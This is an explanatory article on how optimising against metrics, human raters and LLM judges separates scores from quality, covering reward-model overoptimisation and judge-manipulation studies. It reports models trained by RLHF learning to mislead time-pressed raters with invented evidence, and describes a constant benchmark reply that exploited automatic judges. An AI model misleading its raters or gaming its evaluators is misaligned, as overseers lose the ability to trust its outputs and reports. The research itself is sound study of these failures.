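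Many people fall somewhere between gaming a metric and improving. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who may not fully understand the classification rule or how their features affect one another. An agent who misunderstands the rule may waste effort on features that don't affect the classification. An agent who misunderstands how features affect one another may game the rule while trying to improve.

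Intent matters more when deciding what to do about gaming. A developer can ask an agent that knows about a trick not to use it, and the agent may comply, but to stop blind selection from using the trick, the developer has to change the metric or the selection. Deliberate gaming is not always blameworthy. For example, few people would object to a qualified applicant adding keywords to get past a crude filter. Miller and colleagues note that the label "gaming" usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system, and they cite an argument that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a decision rule treats them.

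Xu and colleagues' tests do not depend on intent, because the researchers make the changes themselves. This also limits the tests, since a metric that resists all six manipulations may still be vulnerable to others. The researchers acknowledge that models may discover new ways to inflate a score, and recommend tests in which an adversary searches for them.

### Gaming human raters

Human raters can also be gamed. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given by ticking a box. Then 458 experienced reviewers each rated either the original or the padded version of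 one review, without knowing that the experiment was about length.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. The 458 raters included 124 meta-reviewers, who are more senior and oversee the reviewing of many papers. Even they scored the padded versions 0.39 points higher.

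The raters' preference for length has some basis. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations, so length may be a useful clue when nobody is padding. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) later found the same weakness in GPT-4o as a judge, which gave higher scores when they added fixed sentences to every response. GPT-4o could have learned this weakness from training on human preferences, but the result does not show that it did.

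Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this difference by separating three easily confused rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a rater with limited time accepts it. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. If confident arguments mislead raters, the training reward may favour such arguments too, and a policy that learns to produce them will mislead the raters.

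They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three set-ups, training the models led raters to accept more outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct.

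| Task and training reward | Change in human acceptance (points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than most people can read in three minutes, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. They would presumably have made fewer mistakes with more time, but developers also collect ratings under time pressure, for the same reasons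 of cost.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the rewards were ordinary. One detection method had scored 99.3 per cent, where 50 is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on their own models, it did no better than chance. So a method that detects deliberately planted deception may miss a model that has learned to mislead people as a side effect of training.

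If raters can be swayed, a metric that agrees with them more closely may be a worse guide to quality. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness, defined as passing the full set of about 34 tests, correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who chose between the two measures by correlation with human ratings would have picked the two-test check, but the model trained on it learned to write faulty programs that passed all the tests the raters devised.

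## Why optimisation separates a score from quality

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which optimisation can separate a score from quality, as it did with the two-test check. They call these mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but they need different remedies.

### Four mechanisms

Consider a judge of peer reviews that gives longer reviews higher scores.

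*Regressional* failure occurs whenever a metric correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, the longest of 100 reviews is probably better than average, but not by as much as its length suggests. This form of failure seems the easiest to overcome, because an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score.

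*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Among reviews of 200 to 800 words, longer ones may cover more of the paper. A judge trained on such reviews may score a 20,000-word review even higher, though no author would want to read it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the same danger for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Validation on ordinary data does not reveal this failure, because the data contain no texts of that length.

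*Causal* failure happens when changing the metric does not change the goal, even though the two are correlated. Suppose careful reviewers find more problems and therefore write more. An editor who picks the longest existing reviews will then get good ones on average. If the editor instead asks everyone for 300 more words, the reviews will get longer, but the reviewers may not read the papers any more carefully. This can happen without any extreme outputs, since the padded reviews can all be of ordinary length.

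*Adversarial* failure involves someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. A reviewer who wants a prize for high-scoring reviews might find out which judge the conference uses and test hundreds of versions of a review on it before submitting one. Discounting high scores doesn't help much, because the reviewer can adapt to the discount. Gao and his colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

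### Errors that do little harm

Some imperfect metrics are safe to optimise. Suppose the quality of a text, *Q*, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is *S* = *Q* + *X*, where *X* is a normally distributed error, independent of *Q*, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√(1 + σ²). For a correlation of 0.6, σ must be about 1.33, which gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.67.

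For a text with score *s*, the expected quality is

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*X*)) = 0.36*s*.

Suppose a developer generates 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.67, or about 4.2. The expected quality is 0.36 × 4.2, or about 1.5. The score greatly overstates the gain, but a text with a quality of 1.5 is better than about 93 per cent of the texts the model writes.

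Selecting from more texts widens the gap between score and quality, but still improves the text chosen. The highest-scoring of 1,000 texts has an average score of 5.4 and an average quality of 1.9. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, quality rose and then fell, so another mechanism must also have been involved.

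### One rare exploit

Now suppose this judge has one flaw. One output in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give it a score of 10, although its quality is −1. The judge scores the other 999 as before.

This hardly affects the correlation. The covariance between score and quality falls from 1 to 0.99, and the variance of the scores rises from 2.78 to 2.87, so the correlation is now 0.99/√2.87, or about 0.58. A validation study of 300 texts would also probably miss the flaw, because the probability that the sample contains no exploit is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The researcher would need human ratings of about 3,000 texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one exploit.

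Selection finds the exploit much more easily. A score of 10 is six standard deviations above the ordinary average, so the exploit is almost always selected if it is among the candidates. The probability that it is among n candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates, *n* | Chance of selecting the exploit | Average score | Average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
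| 100 | 10% | 4.7 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | −0.98 | 2.21 |

Average quality peaks at around 90 candidates. A developer who picked the best of 10 and asked people about the results would correctly find that they were better than unselected texts. But the developer could not safely conclude that the best of 5,000 would be better still. With 5,000 candidates, the score is almost as high as it can go, and the chosen texts are worse than unselected ones.

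Correlation weights outputs by how common they are, so an error on one output in 1,000 barely affects it. Optimisation selects the highest-scoring outputs, however rare they are, so a judge with a lower correlation can be a better target. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs would give an average quality of 1.3 using a judge with a correlation of only 0.4 but no exploit, compared with 0.08 using the flawed judge.

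Reinforcement learning can train a policy to use the phrase every time, without generating thousands of candidates for each answer. Such a policy has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the starting model, which is only slightly more than the 5.9 of best-of-1,000.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit above has one fixed score. Other judges may make errors of every size, with frequency falling only slowly as the errors get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of optimising against such judges in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ, where *t* is a positive constant. Very large values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal.

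Their main theorem concerns a reward that is heavy-tailed under the starting model. With such a reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily small. It can do this by shifting a small amount of probability to outputs with extremely high reward.

For example, suppose the chance that a score exceeds a large number *x* is 1/*x*³. The starting model then writes an output scoring above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A policy that does so once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, has raised its average score by about 1 or more. The divergence is roughly

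0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.014.

If the policy instead writes an output scoring above a million once in a million attempts, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence falls to about 0.00003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding *x* is e⁻ˣ, the same two policies would each have a divergence of about 1, so choosing rarer outputs would not reduce it.

If quality itself is light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to the starting model cannot gain much of it. The reward can therefore grow without limit while quality barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". This is a serious problem for developers who rely on a divergence penalty to keep training safe. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move the policy far from the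 starting model.

They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the quality of the best policy grow without limit. The same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors appears when a developer accepts outputs above a certain score and keeps raising the threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the accepted outputs end up no better than average, because an extreme score is almost certainly due to an extreme error alone.

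El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Real reward models do not clearly have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The rewards were approximately normal, as were those of a smaller model on 30,000 random strings. Starling's own scores on random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that Starling would overrate. They found some, but these were so improbable that a policy using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35. Its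 average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible strings, so better methods might still find larger errors.

Even light-tailed errors can stop optimisation from improving quality if they depend on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed. Yet a strict enough threshold accepts almost only middling answers whose errors raised their scores, so quality stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao's group saw quality fall even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed.

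Many judges give marks on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. This bound on the reward rules out the catastrophic case, but a judge can still give its top mark to a bad text, and a developer who selects for top marks will eventually find that text.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao and his colleagues measured how fast quality rises and falls under optimisation, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The policies were based on GPT-3, so the measurements come from an earlier generation of models.

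They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and set the starting gold score to zero. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly that gain fades. Both values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

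The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

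The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and it still fitted. This makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. Other results were also fairly regular:

- Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood optimisation for longer. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.
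- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher level. Contrary to what the researchers expected, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning covered far more distance than best-of-*n* for the same effect. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the distance, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

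They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional error, which makes the proxy overestimate improvements in quality from the start. They attribute β mainly to extremal error, because the policy gradually leaves the range of answers on which the proxy was accurate.

These curves are limited evidence about human judgement because they rely on a gold model. The set-up leaves out any mistakes people make when they label answers, and the proxies may resemble the gold model more than any reward model resembles a person.

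### Accuracy before training and results after it

If a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted how well it would withstand optimisation, developers could choose a judge without expensive training experiments. Gao and his colleagues found weak evidence of such a link. Proxies with the same validation loss, a measure of error on held-out comparisons, gave similar results under best-of-1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. Later findings have been more mixed.

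In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation (0.87) between reward models' benchmark scores and their results in best-of-*n*. On most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers tested 113 reward models, then had each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Choosing among 16 answers exerts little optimisation pressure, so the candidates remain typical of what the language model normally writes.

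Reinforcement learning weakened the relation. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same initial policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with low benchmark accuracy tended to produce worse policies. But compatible reward models with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about as well as a comparable model trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3.

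Compatibility between the reward model and the policy's training setup mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own policy instead of downloading the top model. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a collapse later in training.

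Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a much weaker relation. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the gold judge. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in gold score was always below 0.4, and sometimes negative.

Their explanation begins with the way reinforcement learning changes probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, the push that an output receives is

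probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Each output is pushed up by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre output and only 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one, so the mediocre output's probability grows much faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the push on the best output is so small that training can stall for a very long time.

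If the judge mistakenly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the best output is the only one that training reinforces. The error lowers the judge's accuracy but speeds up training. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. They call errors benign if they have little effect, such as a wrong score for an output that is below the policy's average anyway. They call errors harmful if they make a bad output look excellent, or if they make a common bad output look mediocre, since the policy may stall on it.

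They also tested the idea on tasks with two explicit instructions. If a language model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half marks for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Giving marks only for following both could then work better. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work well.

One of their theorems states that wrong rewards for outputs the starting model rarely writes have a negligible effect on training. The exploit example is consistent with this because the guarantee covers a limited training time, and the outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. With one unit of training time, features of length 1 and a reward error of 1, the theorem guarantees that the final policies stay within 0.1 of each other (in total variation distance) only if the outputs have a probability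 below about 1 in 110,000. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 outputs is far too common to qualify. Best-of-*n* selects the exploit as soon as it appears, without the delay that occurs in training.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, though still weakly. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, which suggests that such outputs were not the main reason for the weak correlation in these experiments.

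### Which mistakes matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs. For example, one judge could rank answers correctly except for reversing the order within the best half, while another reverses the order only within the worst half. Both order 75 per cent of pairs correctly and have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with true quality. The table shows the average percentage of the model's ordinary answers that the selected answer beats.

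| Candidates | Judge that reverses the best half | Judge that reverses the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 99.0% |

The two judges are equally useful for choosing between two candidates, but when there are 100, one selects nearly the best answer the model can write and the other selects a middling one. Their correlations do not show this difference.

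Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for reinforcement learning. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so high-scoring answers gain exponentially more weight. In their simulations, optimising against a judge that ranked only the top 10 per cent of answers correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate divergence.

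They then tried to improve judges in this region. Their judge scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it after comparing pairs of answers. "Good" answers came from a weaker model and "great" ones from stronger models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model using each version, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger model of the same size.

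| Rubric | Accuracy among strong answers | Accuracy among weak answers | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

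The accuracy figures count ties as errors, which helps explain why some are below 50 per cent. The second and third rows support the theory best. The rubric from one good pair was more accurate on weak answers, but the rubric from one great pair was more accurate on strong answers and trained the better model. The last two rows fit the theory less well, since the rubric that trained the best model was not the most accurate on strong answers. Diversity may have helped in a way that these accuracy figures don't capture.

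Better rubrics also delayed overoptimisation. In longer training runs, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly with the first rubric and with those refined using a single pair. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the improvement could reflect its own preferences. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last.

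The two theories disagree about mediocre answers because they describe different parts of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate the ideal policy for a given penalty, in which errors in scoring mediocre answers matter little. Shang and colleagues study how long a policy takes to improve, and a mediocre answer can stall it for most of that time. A developer with a fixed training budget may never get close to the ideal policy.

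Accuracy also may not show whether a judge tells answers apart at all. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that decided whether an answer met each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using two judges, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the results.

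The ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, did the rating. But ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked its verdicts against a majority vote of three larger models.

The likely reason is that true-or-false verdicts produce many ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, even if every verdict is correct. A 10-point scale separates more answers, so it can be more useful for training even if its ordering is slightly less accurate.

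In other comparisons, the more accurate way of judging also tended to train better policies. Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate judge in five of eight. Judging all the criteria in one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16. Many of the differences between trained policies were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the pattern across settings is more informative than any single comparison.

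Judges were more consistently useful for selecting answers from a policy that did not change. For this test the researchers kept GPT-OSS-20B and replaced the weaker judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points for the best of 4 to 17.2 for the best of 40. As in the training experiments, the grader was a larger relative of one of the judges, so some of the measured gain may come from preferences that the two models share.

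## Judges that agree with people but are easily inflated

Testing a judge on degraded and manipulated text can reveal its weaknesses without any training. Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-4o in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024).

They first checked GPT-4o's scores against an instructor's grades. Students on a graduate machine-learning course had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and the instructor graded each review A, B or C. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the grades at 0.54, higher than any other metric in the study. ROUGE-L scores correlated at −0.24.

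They then took reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and altered them in six ways. The table gives the change in GPT-4o's average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 |
| Delete every other sentence, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 |
| Replace it with a review written from the paper's abstract alone | +0.72 |
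| Rephrase it with GPT-4o | +0.19 |
| Rephrase it with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 |
| Add the same empty sentences to every review | +0.11 |

GPT-4o easily detected that half the sentences were missing. Yet it scored reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract 0.72 standard deviations above reviews by people who could read the whole paper. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that difference puts the average Claude review above about 76 per cent of the human ones. Part of the difference probably comes from style, since a language model's prose replaced a person's. But rephrasing also changed the prose and added only 0.10 to 0.19, so style is unlikely to explain all of it.

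### Four judges on seven datasets

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published a larger set of tests, using seven datasets in three fields:

- For peer review, they used 300 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and two sets of student reviews, one of 534 and one of 165.
- For summarisation, they used 800 summaries of news articles and 50 summaries of opinions.
- For question answering, they used 320 long answers on topics such as mathematics and technology, and 400 answers to medical questions.

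Four of the datasets have numerical human ratings, which the researchers used to calculate correlations. For the degradations and manipulations, they cut the larger datasets to about 200 texts.

Some manipulations suit only certain kinds of text, so the researchers applied all six to each set of reviews, four to each set of answers, and only rephrasing and filler to the summaries, which makes 30 tests per judge. The degradations added another 37. The researchers counted a change in score as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, so a judge unaffected by the manipulations would still fail one or two of the 30 tests by chance.

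| Judge | ρ, larger set of student reviews | ρ, smaller set of student reviews | ρ, news summaries | ρ, medical answers | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 26 | 10 |

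GPT-5-mini agreed best with people on three of the four datasets, but 19 of the 30 manipulations raised its scores. Its correlation of 0.63 on the smaller set of student reviews was the highest of any metric on any dataset, yet all six manipulations raised its scores on that set.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average correlation and was also the easiest to inflate, so correlation may partly indicate how well a judge resists manipulation. However, four judges are too few to establish a link, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed least often, failed 60 per cent of the manipulation tests.

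### Which manipulations worked

Adding up the results for all four judges shows which manipulations worked most often.

| Manipulation | Peer review | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging every claim | 12 of 12 | – | 8 of 8 |
| Exaggerating every claim | 12 of 12 | – | 7 of 8 |
| Rephrasing | 12 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| More favourable tone | 8 of 12 | – | – |
| Less favourable tone | 7 of 12 | – | – |
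| Empty filler | 7 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Scores for peer reviews were the easiest to inflate, partly because the researchers tried more manipulations on reviews. But rephrasing and filler, which they tried in all three fields, also worked more often on reviews.

Hedging and exaggeration are opposites, yet both almost always raised the score, so the judges cannot simply have been rewarding caution or confidence. A more likely explanation is that a language model rewrote the text in both cases and made it read better. On the larger set of student reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations after hedging, after exaggeration and after plain rephrasing. GPT-4o-mini's rose by 0.74, 0.52 and 0.52 respectively. But rewriting may not fully explain the increases, because on the long answers hedging and exaggeration significantly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, while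 rephrasing did not.

Some of the rephrasing failures may reflect real gains in clarity, because the instructions let the model reorganise the review, though not add facts or change opinions. Even excluding the rephrasing tests, the judges failed between 13 and 19 of the other 23.

Many of the rises were small. A gain of 0.13 standard deviations moves a text from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile, which a paired test on 200 texts can detect but an individual writer might hardly notice. Others were very large, such as the 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations that a more favourable tone added to GPT-4o-mini's scores on the three sets of reviews. The newer judges did better on tone. On the larger set of student reviews, a more favourable one slightly lowered both Claude models' scores and did not change GPT-5-mini's.

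Even with the same judge, the effect of filler depended on the set of reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.77 standard deviations when the researchers added filler to the smaller set of student reviews, but raised them by 0.10 on the larger set and by 0.14 on the ICLR reviews. A developer who tested the judge only on the smaller set would have concluded that it penalises filler.

Judges from different companies also react differently to length. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which the longer response contained filler. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer response, Claude somewhat preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter response was missing real content, all the judges chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could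 therefore tell useful length from padding fairly well, while the other three seem to have favoured length in both cases.

### Texts written from very little information

The judges were much better at detecting degradations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 31 degradation tests that did not involve surface reports (texts written from weak material), but failed four of the six that did.

Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the surface reports. The table shows how the average score changed, in standard deviations, when these replaced the original texts.

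| Dataset | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews (smaller set) | −1.57 | −1.65 | −1.52 |
| ICLR reviews | +0.18 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| News summaries | +0.47 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Opinion summaries | −1.81 | −2.51 | −1.28 |
| Long answers | +0.81 | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| Medical answers | +1.21 | +1.18 | +1.01 |

A rise of 1.18 standard deviations would move an average medical answer past about 88 per cent of the originals. GPT-5-mini raised its scores for Claude's answers by almost as much as the Claude models did, so the judges were not just favouring their own writing.

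It is less clear that the judges were wrong. For question answering, the weak material was the question itself, so the surface report was Claude Haiku 4.5's answer without further sources, which could be correct and complete. The researchers say only that surface reports sometimes omit important information. The test assumes that the new answers are worse, and doctors would have to rate both sets to check this.

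The news summaries raise a similar doubt. Claude saw only the headline and first paragraph, but news articles usually put their main points there. The first paragraph doesn't help in this way with opinion summaries, and all the judges marked those surface reports down heavily. The judges may therefore notice missing information when comparing the text with the reference makes it obvious, but overlook gaps in a text that fluently covers the expected points.

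The clearest failures came from GPT-4o-mini. On the smaller set of student reviews and on the ICLR reviews, its scores did not fall significantly when a review of a different piece of work replaced the original. Yet its scores on those student reviews correlated with human ratings at 0.53. It may have scored reviews on how much they resembled a good review in general, regardless of whether they were about the right project.

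### Word overlap and embeddings

Older metrics are not a safe alternative. On the larger set of student reviews, Xu and colleagues found that BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all correlated negatively with human ratings, from −0.13 to −0.33. BLEU and BERTScore also hardly changed on that set when the original review was replaced with a review of a different essay.

BERTScore rose by 1.33 standard deviations when the researchers drastically shortened the ICLR reviews. BLEU, which penalises short texts, fell by 3.78. Rephrasing raised ROUGE-L by 0.47 on the larger set of student reviews and lowered it by 1.97 on the smaller one, perhaps because the new wording happened to be closer to the references in the larger set and further from them in the smaller. A writer who knew the reference could match its wording deliberately.

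### A constant reply that beat real systems

The tests above change individual texts. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme test, in which a system gave the same uninformative reply to every instruction.

One of the benchmarks they used was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Rankings on benchmarks of this kind correlate highly with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better answer.

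| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified system at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The reply exploited the judge's difficulty in telling the text it was judging from the format in which the benchmark presented it. Replies that merely praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues refined their reply with an automatic search that used the judge's verdicts. They prepared it without using any of the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this.

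The constant reply's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9 per cent before the length correction. The correction inflated its score by nearly ten more points because the reply was short.

The high correlation with human votes came from systems that were trying to answer the questions, and none of them behaved like this one. A person reading the reply would have rejected it immediately, so the attack is easy to catch by hand, but readers of a leaderboard that publishes only win rates have no replies to inspect. The researchers also warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to produce less conspicuous replies.

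### Search systems and their judges

A system can also inflate its scores by resembling the judge, even if nobody intends to cheat. This is especially clear in research on search engines, where a ranker orders passages by their relevance to a query and assessors then grade how relevant each passage is. Researchers combine the grades into a score called NDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant passages come first. Language models increasingly do the grading, but estimating relevance is also the ranker's task.

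*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that an LLM judge is another ranker, and that its scores are not equivalent to human judgements. If a ranker and a judge make the same mistakes, the judge will score the ranker's mistakes as successes.

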